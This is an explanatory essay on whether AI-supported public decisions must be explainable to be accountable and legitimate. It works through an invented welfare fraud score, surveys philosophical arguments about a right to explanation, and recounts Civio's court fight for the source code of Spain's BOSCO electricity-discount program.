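# Explainability as a basis for the accountability and legitimacy of AI-supported decisions

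## What explanation, accountability and legitimacy mean

Explainability is the degree to which someone can give an account of why a decision came out as it did, in a form the audience can understand and use. An AI-supported decision is a decision about a person that a model makes, or that a human makes using a model's output. Tax offices use models to choose whom to audit, banks use them to approve loans, and welfare agencies use them to pick claimants for fraud investigations. The system's user is usually a caseworker or loan officer, not the person affected by the decision.

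Courts, auditors and parliaments usually want an explanation so that they can hold the decision-maker to account, while affected people usually want to know whether they have reason to accept the result. An explanation that serves one purpose may be useless for the other. Philosophers also dispute whether decision-makers owe anyone an explanation at all.

### A fraud score, layer by layer

Consider an invented welfare agency that scores its claimants for their risk of fraud. For each claimant it computes

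z = −3 + 0.5 × missed appointments + 0.4 × recent house moves + 0.1 × years on benefit

and converts z into a risk between 0 and 1 by the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). Statisticians call this a logistic regression, and it is about as simple as a useful predictive model gets. The agency investigates everyone whose risk exceeds 0.35. One claimant has missed two appointments, moved house three times and spent four years on benefit. For her, z is −3 + 1 + 1.2 + 0.4 = −0.4, which gives a risk of 0.40, and the agency opens an investigation. Had she moved twice instead of three times, z would have been −0.8 and the risk 0.31, and the agency would have left her alone.

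Suppose she asks how this works and the agency gives her its source code, the instructions its programmers wrote. In machine learning, the code specifies how to train and run a model, but what the model learned is stored separately, as weights. With a programmer friend's help, she finds a routine that searches for the weights that best fit past cases. She also finds a line that multiplies a list of inputs by the weights, adds up the results and applies the formula for the risk. With different weights, the same code could score loan applicants or forecast rain.

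The model weights, here −3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, are the numbers the model learned from data. Anyone who has these weights and the names of the inputs can recompute any claimant's score, and can see that each additional move multiplies the estimated odds of fraud by e^0.4, or about 1.5. The threshold of 0.35, by contrast, was chosen by someone at the agency. If the scores are accurate, in the sense that about 40 of every 100 claimants who score 0.40 have committed fraud, then at that score the agency investigates 60 innocent people to find the 40. Whoever set the threshold made a policy decision that this is tolerable.

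The model's weights come from its training data, the agency's records of earlier claimants and of which ones investigators found to have committed fraud. The 0.4 arose because investigators found fraud more often among frequent movers. Frequent movers may cheat more, or investigators may have looked harder at them and so found more. De Laat (2017) warns in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* that prejudice can enter a model through the labels that people attach to past cases. The model's results can then reinforce that prejudice. Busuioc (2020) describes in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* how police who patrol a district that a model wrongly rated as high in crime make more arrests there, and the arrests become the model's next training data.

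Transparency can also cover the surrounding procedure, meaning everything people do with the score. This includes whether a caseworker may overrule it, whether the agency stops payments while it investigates, and how old the address records are. Nobody could learn these details from the code, the weights or the training data, and they may matter more to the claimant than all three. De Laat concludes that any call for transparency has to specify what an organisation should disclose and to whom.

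### What the claimant could learn

For a model this small, an explanation of the whole model is one line of arithmetic, and an explanation of one decision is the same line with three values filled in. With larger models, explaining one decision no longer explains the whole model, and different people need each kind of explanation. An auditor who suspects that the agency burdens some group unfairly needs the whole model, or at least its results across many claimants. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that people who each check only their own decision cannot detect discrimination, which shows only when people's decisions are compared. Such checking also deals poorly with departures from the rule that favour the person checking.

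The claimant mostly wants an account of her own case. The agency could give her a feature attribution, which states how much each input contributed to the output. Of the 2.6 points that raised z from −3 to −0.4, house moves contributed 1.2, missed appointments 1.0 and years on benefit 0.4. These shares are measured against a claimant with zeros for every input, and a different starting point would give different shares. The agency could instead offer a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the result. One fewer house move would have been enough, as would one fewer missed appointment, which would have lowered the risk to 0.29, or three fewer years on benefit. All three statements are true, and the agency chooses which one to put in the letter.

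These explanations are also faithful, meaning they describe what actually produced the output. A letter citing a "routine check" would be plausible but false.

A faithful explanation gives her a way to contest the decision, that is, to demand that the agency revoke it because it was wrong. If the agency's register counted a stay in hospital as a change of address, the true number of moves is two, and under its own rule the agency should not have opened the file. Contesting differs from recourse, which means being able to act to get a better decision next time. Her recourse is more limited, because she can keep her appointments but cannot undo her past moves.

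She still does not know why moving house should count. For that she needs a justification, an account of why a decision, or the use of a system, is right or permitted. De Laat distinguishes data that measure what is being judged from data that only help to predict it. Reviews of the food measure what a restaurant ranking is about, whereas a history of credit card use only helps to predict whether someone will repay a loan. House moves are also only predictive. Undeclared wages can be part of benefit fraud itself, but people move because a lease ran out or to get away from a violent partner. An official might reply that the records show a correlation. That does explain the 0.4, but an explanation can be true without justifying the use of the correlation. The official would also have to argue that the correlation reflects fraud and not the habits of earlier investigators, and that an investigation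 is a light enough burden to impose on the basis of a correlation.

### Why disclosure may not be enough

Burrell, in *How the machine thinks* (2016), traces the opacity of machine learning systems to three sources. Companies and states keep some systems secret on purpose. Other systems are opaque to people who lack the technical knowledge to understand them, even with full documentation. The third source is machine learning itself, at the scale at which it becomes useful. The distinction matters because disclosure removes secrecy and an expert can help readers who lack technical knowledge, but neither does much about the opacity that comes from scale.

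Secrecy can keep a method hidden even when nothing about it is technically difficult. Busuioc recounts how Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld a six-year prison sentence although the trial judge had referred to a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, whose method neither the court nor the defendant had seen. In the fraud example, withholding the four numbers would be secrecy, while a claimant who has never met an exponential faces the problem of literacy. Scale is barely a problem there, but it would become one if the agency replaced its formula with a neural network of many layers and millions of weights. Publishing those weights would give readers an enormous file in which no single number represents house moves.

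Engineers can train a second, simpler model to mimic a large one and use it to explain the large one's decisions. Busuioc objects that the simpler model only approximates the original and may rely on different variables, so the explanation may not be faithful. Busuioc wants public bodies to prefer models that people can read directly, and cites research in which models with two or three inputs predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did. That result is encouraging for similar tasks, but it does not establish that simple models will match complex ones everywhere.

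Kroll and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, make the best-known argument against relying on open code. They argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair, though people sometimes leave out the "often" when they repeat the claim.

Publishing the code is often insufficient, partly because reading code is a poor way to predict what a program will do. The Heartbleed flaw, a common programming error that endangered much of the internet's traffic, remained for two years in code that anyone could read. With machine learning, the code shows how the system learns but not the rule it learned, as in the fraud example. Even when the rule is fully public, it remains unclear whether the agency applied it to a particular claimant, or whether an official who disliked her singled her out and cited it afterwards. Where a system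 involves chance, as a visa lottery does, an insider could rerun the draw until the names they wanted came up, without changing the published code.

Disclosure is often unnecessary because cryptography can provide some of the same assurance. Before scoring anyone, the agency could publish a cryptographic commitment to its weights, which would keep them secret but prevent the agency from changing them undetected. It could then attach to each decision a zero-knowledge proof, which would let an outsider verify that the score of 0.40 came from the committed weights and this claimant's data without seeing either. These tools secure what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, which means that the decision-maker fixed the rule in advance and applied it consistently. They see good reasons for seeking this without full disclosure, since a published list of warning signs helps tax cheats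 avoid them, and the data may be private.

They also state explicitly that procedural regularity does not make a rule a good one. An agency could prove that it had counted every claimant's house moves in the same way, even if it should not have counted them at all. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to their article, Kim (2017) argues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes and not in the code. If poor housing forces some groups to move more often, the agency will investigate those groups more often even if it applies its formula in the same way to everyone.

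De Laat would answer the objections to openness by giving oversight bodies everything and the general public, at least for now, less. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) add in *Transparent to whom?* that, with either audience, an organisation can share all its code and documents and still not be transparent if the recipients do not understand them. They argue that algorithms need a critical audience, people who are both able and inclined to find fault. By that standard, an oversight body with no statistician on its staff would not be a critical audience.

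### Accountability

Much of the writing on AI borrows its definition of accountability from Bovens, a scholar of public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An agency that voluntarily posts its code online meets almost none of these conditions. Bovens therefore treats transparency as an aid to accountability rather than a form of it, because transparency need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Consulting claimants before launching a model also falls outside the definition, because an actor is held accountable for what it has already done.

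Bovens argues that accountability requires the possibility of consequences, without which an actor is merely supplying information, though some theorists hold that reporting and debate are enough. The consequences need not be formal. An ombudsman who cannot fine anybody may still secure redress. People also use "accountable" to praise officials who behave openly and fairly. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates this virtue, which conscientious officials can have even if nobody can question them, from the mechanism just described.

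Public bodies answer to several forums, and each wants a different account. A court would ask the fraud agency whether the law lets it use address records. An audit office might ask how many investigations found nothing, and statisticians might ask whether anyone tested the model on new cases. Parliament would ask the minister why the government wants such a model. The arithmetic of z = −0.4 helps answer some of these questions but is irrelevant to others. The claimant is a weak forum because she can ask questions but cannot impose consequences unless she can take the matter to a court or an ombudsman.

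When many people contribute to a decision, a forum has difficulty identifying whom to hold accountable. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. A contractor built the fraud model, an analyst picked the inputs, a manager set the threshold and a caseworker opened the file. Bovens describes the conduct of large organisations as a mix of traditions and decisions that can't be traced to anyone. A forum can hold the organisation itself liable, make its head answer for everyone, or in principle make any member answer for the organisation. Bovens thinks it is most morally adequate to judge each official by their own contribution, which requires records of who contributed what.

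Busuioc applies this scheme to AI in three phases: information, explanation or justification, and consequences. Each phase depends on the one before, so a claimant who cannot find out what counted against her cannot effectively demand redress. The model is never the actor, and responsibility stays with the people who build, buy and use it. An agency cannot excuse itself by saying that its system is inscrutable, because it chose that system. When a human decides with a model's help, an explanation must cover how the model arrived at 0.40 and what the caseworker did with that number. Psychologists have documented automation bias, a tendency to defer to automated recommendations, and a caseworker who opens a file on every flag adds little beyond formal approval.

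Busuioc concludes that a model should be neither secret nor impossible to interpret where the stakes for individuals are high. Kroll and colleagues hold that accountability is feasible even when details must stay secret. The disagreement narrows once it is clear what the forum has to judge. A court can judge whether the agency followed its rule without seeing the model's weights, provided it has a sound proof. But somebody with the power to object has to know that the rule includes house moves in order to judge whether the agency should have had it.

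### Legitimacy

"Legitimacy" has a descriptive and a normative sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the descriptive sense to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom an authority is legitimate when the people under it believe in it. In the normative sense, an authority is legitimate when it has the right to rule, whatever anyone believes. For AI-supported decisions, perceived legitimacy means that those affected believe the decision-maker has the right to decide, and normative legitimacy means that it does have that right.

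Perceived legitimacy can differ from normative legitimacy in either direction. Claimants might accept a fraud score because they think computers are neutral, even though the agency has no lawful basis for using their addresses. They might also distrust a lawful and carefully tested system because an earlier one did harm. Surveys and experiments measure perceived legitimacy, and they cannot establish normative legitimacy however many claimants are satisfied. A legitimate institution can also make mistakes. The philosopher John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate and yet unjust, and similarly, an agency with every right to investigate fraud will sometimes investigate an innocent person.

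The political theorist David Beetham thought Weber's account was incomplete. He argued that power is legitimate because its holders can justify it in terms of beliefs that the people under it hold, and that it is not enough for those people to think it legitimate. Explanation can play a limited part in this by showing claimants what there is to justify. *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer, 2022) divides the challenges that algorithms pose to legitimacy into input (who had a say in the rules), throughput (how the process runs) and output (what results it brings). Telling one claimant about her three house moves mainly addresses throughput. It gives her no say in whether moves should count, and no evidence that the investigations catch fraud.

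### Questions to put to a case

Real systems mix explanation, accountability and legitimacy together. For example, a government that has published some code may announce that its decisions are now accountable. Five questions help to distinguish the three concepts.

1. What was open? The answer may be the code, the weights, the training data, the surrounding procedure or some part of these, and it may be open to an inspector and closed to everyone else.
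2. Who could understand it? A document counts for little until someone with the skill and a motive to criticise has read it.
3. What did the decision-maker tell the affected person? It may have described the system in general or given reasons for this decision, and the reasons may or may not have been faithful.
4. Could the person contest the decision? That takes enough information to find an error, and somebody with the power to revoke the decision who will listen.
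5. Who had to answer, to which forum, and what could happen to them if the answer was bad?

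## Whether people are owed an explanation

Suppose the welfare agency in the fraud example refuses to tell the claimant anything. It points out that its model is lawful and has a good record, and says it owes her only a correct decision. Philosophers disagree about whether that reply is acceptable, partly because they are arguing about different claims.

Some hold that explanation is necessary for legitimacy, so an agency has no right to make a decision that nobody can explain. A more modest view is that explanation is one useful means alongside audits, appeals and better results. Hardly anyone argues that explanation is sufficient, so that an agency which explains its decisions has done all it needs to do. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) makes an influential case for such a right but grants that explaining a benefit refusal cannot overturn it without an appeals process. The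 dispute is over whether explanations are necessary or merely useful. Those who think they are merely useful must also decide whether they are useful enough to be a right, since a right places burdens on others.

### Being able to speak up for oneself

Vredenburgh starts from Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the police arrest without telling him the charge. He can neither adjust his conduct to the rules nor show that the court has made a mistake. He lacks what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to put one's interests to decision-makers, plan around their rules and get their errors corrected.

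1. A constraint on decision-makers is a right if it protects a weighty and widespread interest from a real threat, does so better than the alternatives, and has a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.
2. People have such an interest in informed self-advocacy when they deal with hierarchical institutions they cannot avoid.
3. Opaque rules threaten that interest, whether an algorithm or an office applies them.
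4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
5. Decision-makers can supply explanations at a tolerable cost.

The second and third premises are hard to deny for a welfare claimant, who cannot choose to deal with a different state. The fourth is weaker. Vredenburgh tests it on the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. All the employers used personality tests, and a friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. No employer ever explained the rejections, so evidence of possible wrongdoing seems to have been enough for the complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants have no lawyer for a father and would not have seen that the score was open to challenge. To see that, they would need the employer's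 reasons for thinking the test relevant to the job. This is a fair reply, but Behm's advantage was having a lawyer, and a free lawyer with good audit data might help other applicants as much as an explanation would.

Vredenburgh's defence of the fifth premise partly concedes this. A simple explanation may be too crude to act on, while one tailored to each person would cost too much. Vredenburgh therefore asks for a high-level description of the rule, the main reasons for it, and general information about what leads to good outcomes, such as what helps borrowers repay, along with experts who would help people use this information free of charge. When Indiana automated its welfare administration, a state senator complained that people received notices citing "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to ask which signature was missing. Under Vredenburgh's proposal, the fraud agency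 would have to disclose that house moves raise the score and why it thinks they should, but not the claimant's figure of 1.2 points.

Some models cannot be summarized even roughly. For these, Vredenburgh holds that whether explanation is strictly necessary depends on what the institution distributes. If it distributes serious harms or entitlements, and people have no chance to understand how to comply with its rules, the right to explanation forbids the opaque procedure. If it distributes scarce benefits, more abstract explanations are enough, as long as they leave applicants equally well placed.

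Other defenders of explanation think self-advocacy is too narrow a foundation. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, count Grant and colleagues (2025) and Dishaw (2025) among those who look for something more basic. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, cites Grant and colleagues on how algorithmic systems can fail to give people due consideration. On that view, a claimant who gains little from self-advocacy, because she has no wish to appeal and nothing to plan, can still object that nobody properly considered her case. Huang and Grote report that Dishaw thinks justifying an algorithmic decision means giving the reasons for that particular decision. If Dishaw is right, a high-level account of the rule is not enough, and complex models face a much harder test than Vredenburgh's.

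### Being able to judge those who govern

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that the agency owes an account mainly to the political community, rather than to the claimant. The argument starts from the claim that power over others threatens liberty, equality and collective self-determination, even when those who hold it use it well. Those who govern where the stakes are high must therefore follow proper procedures and have the public's authorisation. Under Lazar's publicity requirement, a reasonably competent citizen must also be able to tell whether they meet these conditions. Citizens cannot tell without an account of who decides and how, so the powerful owe the political community that account.

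The argument that people are owed an explanation relies mostly on publicity. Lazar imagines a town that secretly picks a hundred litter constables at random and keeps no record of them. When one orders a resident to pick up some litter, the resident cannot check that the constable is genuine, so Lazar concludes that the town has given its constables no authority. Even if that is right, the example may not show much about models, because a badge would solve the problem without explaining how the constable decides whom to stop. Lazar's more direct argument is stronger. The public sets limits on what officials may do, and it cannot enforce them unless it can see whether officials respect them. If an agency secretly scored people on forbidden data, no one would be able to object.

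For publicity, Lazar wants citizens to be able to learn which rule a system applies, what data its makers trained it on, whether a trivial change in the inputs would flip the result, and who made the choices and on whose authority. This does not require a detailed account of the model's inner workings, as the word "explainability" might suggest. The government does not have to explain every decision, as long as it could do so on demand, and an account of the whole system will often be enough.

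Where openness would help people game a system, Lazar would let the government explain itself to elected representatives, in private if need be. This deals with the worry about tax cheats. But if a parliamentary committee can receive the explanation on everyone's behalf, the claimant has little reason to expect an explanation herself, unless she also relies on Vredenburgh's argument or one like it.

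### Reasons that citizens can accept

Even if an agency explains its rule perfectly, a person may still reject it, as the claimant may reject the use of house moves. Binns (2018) would settle such conflicts by public reason, an idea associated with Rawls. On this view, decisions must be "justifiable by common principles", in words quoted by Huang and Grote, and must not depend on claims that citizens might reasonably reject. Neither side can then prevail merely by insisting on its own standards. But the common principles must be specific enough to decide whether house moves may count, and reasonable people may disagree about whether they should.

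Pamuk objects instead that citizens become passive recipients of justifications if the standard lies beyond political dispute. Pamuk would have governments defend their systems, on possibly partisan grounds, to a public that can reject the defence and punish them for it. Lazar worries that a justification alone leaves out how the decision was made. An official might open the right file without authority and for a bad reason, and a sound argument for opening it would conceal both faults.

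A narrower argument applies to public authorities. A caseworker's authority comes from laws that parliament passed. To exercise it, the caseworker must connect the decision to the law and the facts of the case, in terms the affected person can follow. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, draws on Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari (2024) for the view that a decision without this connection fails a basic test of democratic legitimacy. Risk scores have trouble meeting this standard. If the legal question is whether a claimant hid income, the score shows only that she resembles people who did. That resemblance is not a reason to stop her benefit, but it might be an adequate reason to open a file, provided the law lets the agency choose whom to check by statistical risk and the agency admits to doing so. The argument therefore applies most strongly to systems that replace decisions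 for which officials used to give reasons.

Abiri equates legitimacy with perceived legitimacy, meaning recognition by the governed. Recognition depends partly on reasons that people can follow, so Abiri treats opacity as a defect in legitimacy even when the outputs are correct. Experiments have tested whether reasons have this effect. Abiri does not require anyone to analyse each output in detail. Where that is infeasible, authorities can publish stable principles for the system, send short letters giving reasons when the consequences are serious, and offer a second review.

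The letters are the least reliable of these substitutes. If nobody can tell why the model produced an output, the reasons in the letter must come from elsewhere. If a person decided the case afresh, the letter can accurately report that person's reasons. Otherwise the reasons are a guess, and a convincing guess may win as much recognition as the truth. Abiri's argument gives governments a strong motive to explain themselves, but establishing a duty to do so also requires a normative argument like Vredenburgh's or Lazar's.

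### Which companies have the duty

The argument from parliament's authority applies only to the state, because a bank that refuses a loan is not carrying out parliament's will. Pamuk's demand for political justification also concerns governments. Public reason can constrain companies too, though a democratic government plausibly faces a stricter version.

Vredenburgh extends the right to an explanation further into the private sector. The right applies to any hierarchical institution that unavoidably exercises coercive or manipulative power, or that distributes goods that matter for justice. Credit and jobs can be such goods, although Vredenburgh leaves open how many hiring decisions the right covers.

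Lazar includes companies that govern, meaning they set, implement and enforce the norms an institution works by. Online platforms do this with copyright. Governments leave enforcement to them and hold them liable if they remove too little, so the platforms remove too much and in effect rewrite the law without authorisation. Lazar doubts that users authorise this by consenting to the terms of service, because they have no reasonable alternative to digital life and the data they share reveal things about people who never consented. It is less clear that a lender governs anyone by turning down one application, so a refused borrower would do better to rely on Vredenburgh's argument.

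Abiri also includes companies whose rules feel public in their effects, such as those that run search engines or develop leading AI models. Procedures like those of Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, can make those decisions less arbitrary, but they cannot establish why Meta should have so much power over public speech.

### Whether human decision-makers do any better

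People's reasoning is opaque too. A caseworker who opens a file may sincerely cite a reason that played no part in the decision. Zerilli and colleagues therefore asked in 2019 whether demands for transparency hold algorithms to a double standard. Lazar points out that if legitimacy requires explanations, and humans can offer only rationalisations after the fact, the legitimacy of human government is also in doubt.

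Lazar replies that institutions can explain decisions without reporting anyone's private thoughts. A tribunal can check which procedure an official followed, what evidence was on file, what rationale the official gave and whether similar cases came out the same way. An agency that uses a model can answer the same questions. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, adds that people can assess the reasons someone gives even if that person's self-knowledge is imperfect. Vredenburgh's right to an explanation applied to human bureaucracies from the start, so it involves no double standard.

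These replies are sound but limited. They don't support campaigners who insist that every model be readable line by line, since nobody can read an official that way. Anyone who wants more from machines than from officials has to point to a relevant difference. One possible difference is scale. No single judge can affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions, but Lazar observes that the company behind the COMPAS reoffending scores could do so by telling its engineers to adopt a different notion of fairness.

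### Whether accuracy is enough

Another group of critics, whose work Buijsman reviews, thinks that a sufficiently accurate system needs no explanation. London (2019) points out that doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work, and that patients suffer if an explainable but less accurate system misses their disease. Durán and Jongsma (2021) hold that a reliable process justifies trust in its results. By their standard, a system that inferred criminality from faces would be unreliable even with a good test score, because experts know that faces don't indicate criminality. Krishnan (2020) argues that auditors can find even discrimination without understanding the model, because it shows up in the pattern of outcomes.

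The argument assumes that good outcomes are what justify a procedure and that a more accurate model produces better outcomes. Where it favours opaque models, it also assumes that making a model explainable reduces its accuracy. This last assumption is weak as a general rule, since the studies Buijsman reviews found no clear trade-off between the two.

Lazar argues that good outcomes don't settle whether people are owed an explanation, since people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kindly dictator. Lazar also thinks the medical example is unusual, because trials can show whether a treatment works and doctors generally want what their patients want. When a judge detains a defendant because a model predicts rearrest, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released. The fraud agency falls between these cases, because its investigations show how many of the people it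 flagged had cheated, but not how many of the others had.

Buijsman accepts the focus on outcomes for the sake of argument but disputes the link between accurate models and good decisions. In a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with or without advice from a model that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time with the advice and 55.5% without it. The advice didn't help largely because participants kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where the model disagreed with them. Too much trust in a model also makes decisions worse. Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 recruiters assess 44 job candidates, and those with an 85% accurate model did worse than those with a 75% accurate one because the better model led them to put in less effort.

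This is good evidence that a model's accuracy does not carry over to the decisions people make with it, but weaker evidence that explanations are the remedy. Buijsman concedes that feature attributions and counterfactuals have brought little or no improvement in most studies, and suspects that they never gave users a real understanding of the model. In studies from 2023 and 2025, explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check did reduce overreliance. These results are encouraging, but they come from only a handful of experiments.

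### Whether anyone can supply or use the explanations

Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that people have good reasons to want explanations but doubts that opaque systems can provide them. A satisfactory explanation would identify what made a difference to the decision and help the person judge whether it was fair, pursue their goals or assess wider social harm. This often requires information about reasons, which may be impossible to extract from an automated system. A right has to be worth the burden it imposes, and Taylor proposes evaluating systems by their outcomes instead of requiring explanations.

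If the agency cannot explain its model, it may have no duty to explain, or it may have a duty not to use the model. Vredenburgh draws the second conclusion where serious harms are at stake. Huang and Grote also note that counterfactual explanations are easy to produce and can, under certain conditions, identify which factors made a difference to a decision, though they find such explanations much less useful for contesting errors.

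People may be unable to use even a true explanation. Grote and Paulo (2025), as reported by Huang and Grote, argue that interpreting such explanations correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which most laypeople lack. The claimant in the fraud example needed help from a programmer friend. Vredenburgh's free experts are meant to solve this problem, but Pamuk warns that intermediaries gain power of their own. Governments often hire them from the firms that built the tools, and they can choose what to reveal. The experts would have to be independent of both the vendor and the agency.

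Pamuk also thinks that an explanation can increase the state's power over the person who receives it. For example, parents might learn from a child protection algorithm that they need to move house or enter treatment to keep their child. They would have little choice but to oby, and no way to question whether the advice made sense. Pamuk would rather have governments justify the system as a whole, including its purpose, what it optimises, how well it does so, and who gains and loses. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media for support of terrorist groups. The public could not judge whether the policy was defensible from a list of the phrases that the tool weighs heavily.

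Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, go furthest, denying that there is such a right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They reject both a right to have specific bureaucratic decisions explained and a right grounded in public reason. MINT Research, the group with which both are affiliated, summarises their view in *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)* as holding that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, although explanations sometimes serve important purposes. This view treats explanation as one means among others and leaves room for duties in particular cases. It may therefore be closer than the title suggests to the view of Vredenburgh, who varies the duty with the stakes.

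### Explaining the decision without explaining the model

Buijsman proposes a way to keep the duty to explain decisions while still using some opaque models. Someone must be able to explain the final decision, but a model can contribute to that decision without being part of the explanation. One system for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests which tests would reduce the doctors' uncertainty. The doctors then diagnose the patient from test results they understand. At one health insurer, a model approves claims that score above a threshold and passes the rest to an employee, who assesses them without the model's help. Customers have no need to contest a payment, and every refusal comes from a person who can give reasons for it. Buijsman's proposal does count against systems whose output is nearly the same as the decision and where a human only checks that output.

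The welfare agency could try something similar. The model would only select files, and investigators would decide on the evidence whether anyone had committed fraud. An explanation of their finding would not need to mention house moves. But the claimant's complaint was about the investigation itself. At the insurer, a low score leads to a closer look by an employee, whereas a fraud investigation can mean intrusive questions and perhaps stopped payments. If that burden is serious, selecting her was already a decision about her, and the agency still has to explain why it chose her file.

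## Spain's electricity discount and the fight for its source code

Spain's energy ministry runs a program called BOSCO that decides who gets the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills. BOSCO checks conditions set out in a public royal decree from 2017, whereas the fraud score in the earlier example depended on weights that a computer had fitted to past cases. But the ministry kept secret how its programmers had turned the decree's conditions into code, and Civio, a non-profit in Madrid that monitors public institutions, needed seven years to get a court to order the code's release.

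Under the decree, people can qualify for the discount in several ways. Households qualify if their income is below a limit, which rises with household size and with circumstances such as a disability. Large families qualify whatever their income, and so do retired people on the minimum pension.

Applicants go to their electricity company, which enters their details into BOSCO. The program consults government records, including tax and social security data, and shows the company one of three results: the applicant meets the requirements, the applicant does not meet them, or the program could not complete the check. The company has to follow the result. According to the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), the Supreme Court judgment that ended the dispute, BOSCO gives a reason only when it could not complete the check, and gives none when it finds that someone does not qualify.

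### Finding errors without the code

Under the new rules, everyone who already had the discount had to apply again by the end of 2018. Civio and Spain's competition regulator, the CNMC, built a web tool that the regulator presented as a simple way for consumers to find out whether they qualified (CNMC, 2018). By the deadline, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Spain*, nearly 1.5 million beneficiaries had been approved, although an estimated 4.5 million people met the criteria. More than half a million applicants had been refused.

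These totals are weak evidence about BOSCO. Many people never applied, because the paperwork put them off or they had not heard of the scheme, and many of the refusals may have been correct. Civio became suspicious because refused applicants began contacting it. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) mentions dozens of calls from people with a good claim to the discount.

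AlgorithmWatch gives the example of a widowed pensioner who applied on grounds of income. She might earn too much to qualify that way and still be entitled to the discount because of her status, but BOSCO would reject her automatically. The decree grants the discount on either ground, but the program stopped once she failed the income test. It would have rejected every widow in her position. A program like this could misapply the law and still pass a test of what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, because it applies a fixed rule consistently.

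Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* records that the ministry had to hand over two documents in 2019, which Civio has since put online with the other case files. The functional analysis describes what the program does and how, and the use cases list the situations an applicant can be in and the program's response to each. From these documents Civio confirmed its suspicion that BOSCO was turning down eligible people, and it then worked with officials on corrections. In court Civio named two faults, the refusals to widows and a demand that large families give a consent the rules did not require.

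People can therefore learn a good deal without seeing the code, and the judge who first heard the case counted this against Civio. He thought the two documents already showed how the system worked and whether it worked correctly. But a specification only describes what a program is supposed to do. Officials can make mistakes when they turn the decree into a specification, and so can programmers when they turn the specification into code. The documents expose only the officials' mistakes. Suppose households qualify under the decree if their income is up to and including a limit, and the specification repeats this, but a programmer writes "less than". Households exactly on the limit would lose the discount, and nobody could tell from the specification. A list of use cases would reveal the error only if it included the program's real output for a household exactly on the limit.

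### Seven years of refusals

Civio filed its request on 17 September 2018. It asked for the specification, the test results, any other document that explained the program, and the source code of the current version. The ministry did not answer, which counts as a refusal in Spain, so Civio complained to the Council for Transparency and Good Governance, the body that hears such disputes. The ministry told the Council that source code was not public information because it was a program, not a document. It also argued that releasing even the specification would endanger national security.

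In February 2019 the Council rejected the security argument because the ministry had barely developed it, and ordered the release of everything except the code. It held that intellectual property protected the code. AlgorithmWatch repeatedly asked the ministry who owned the copyright and got no concrete answer.

Civio went to court that June. Its co-director, David Cabo, said in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with David Cabo from Civio* that the group also wanted to find out which legal tools existed for auditing automated decisions, because it expected many more such decisions.

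The government again argued that releasing the code would be a security risk, this time with expert evidence. The head of the unit that runs BOSCO testified that an attacker who studied the code might find an unknown weakness. The attacker could then mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers or read applicants' records, which include disabilities and whether someone is a victim of gender-based violence. The National Cryptologic Centre, a state security body, said that disclosing any program's code makes its vulnerabilities more severe. A court in Madrid dismissed Civio's case in December 2021, and the National High Court dismissed Civio's appeal in April 2024.

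Both courts also thought that secrecy left applicants' legal protection intact, because the law determines who qualifies and BOSCO is only a tool. The government's lawyers later said that a refused applicant has to prove that she meets the legal conditions, not that the program malfunctioned. This is the government's best argument, and it may be enough for one determined applicant. But she has to suspect a mistake before she can challenge it, and the discount is so small that she has little reason to go to court. AlgorithmWatch put it at 85 euros a year for someone earning less than 940 euros a month. Even if she wins, the program will not be corrected and will keep refusing other widows.

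### What the Supreme Court decided

By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the Transparency Council had changed its position on algorithms and no longer opposed Civio. At the hearing in July 2025, Civio offered to accept only the part of the code that makes the decision, but the court granted it access to the whole program in its judgment of 11 September.

The Tribunal Supremo bases its decision partly on democracy, because access to public information lets citizens take part in public affairs, criticise those in power and check that officials obey the law. When authorities automate decisions about people's rights, they have to explain clearly how the algorithms work. This resembles Lazar's argument that citizens must be able to tell whether officials stay within their limits.

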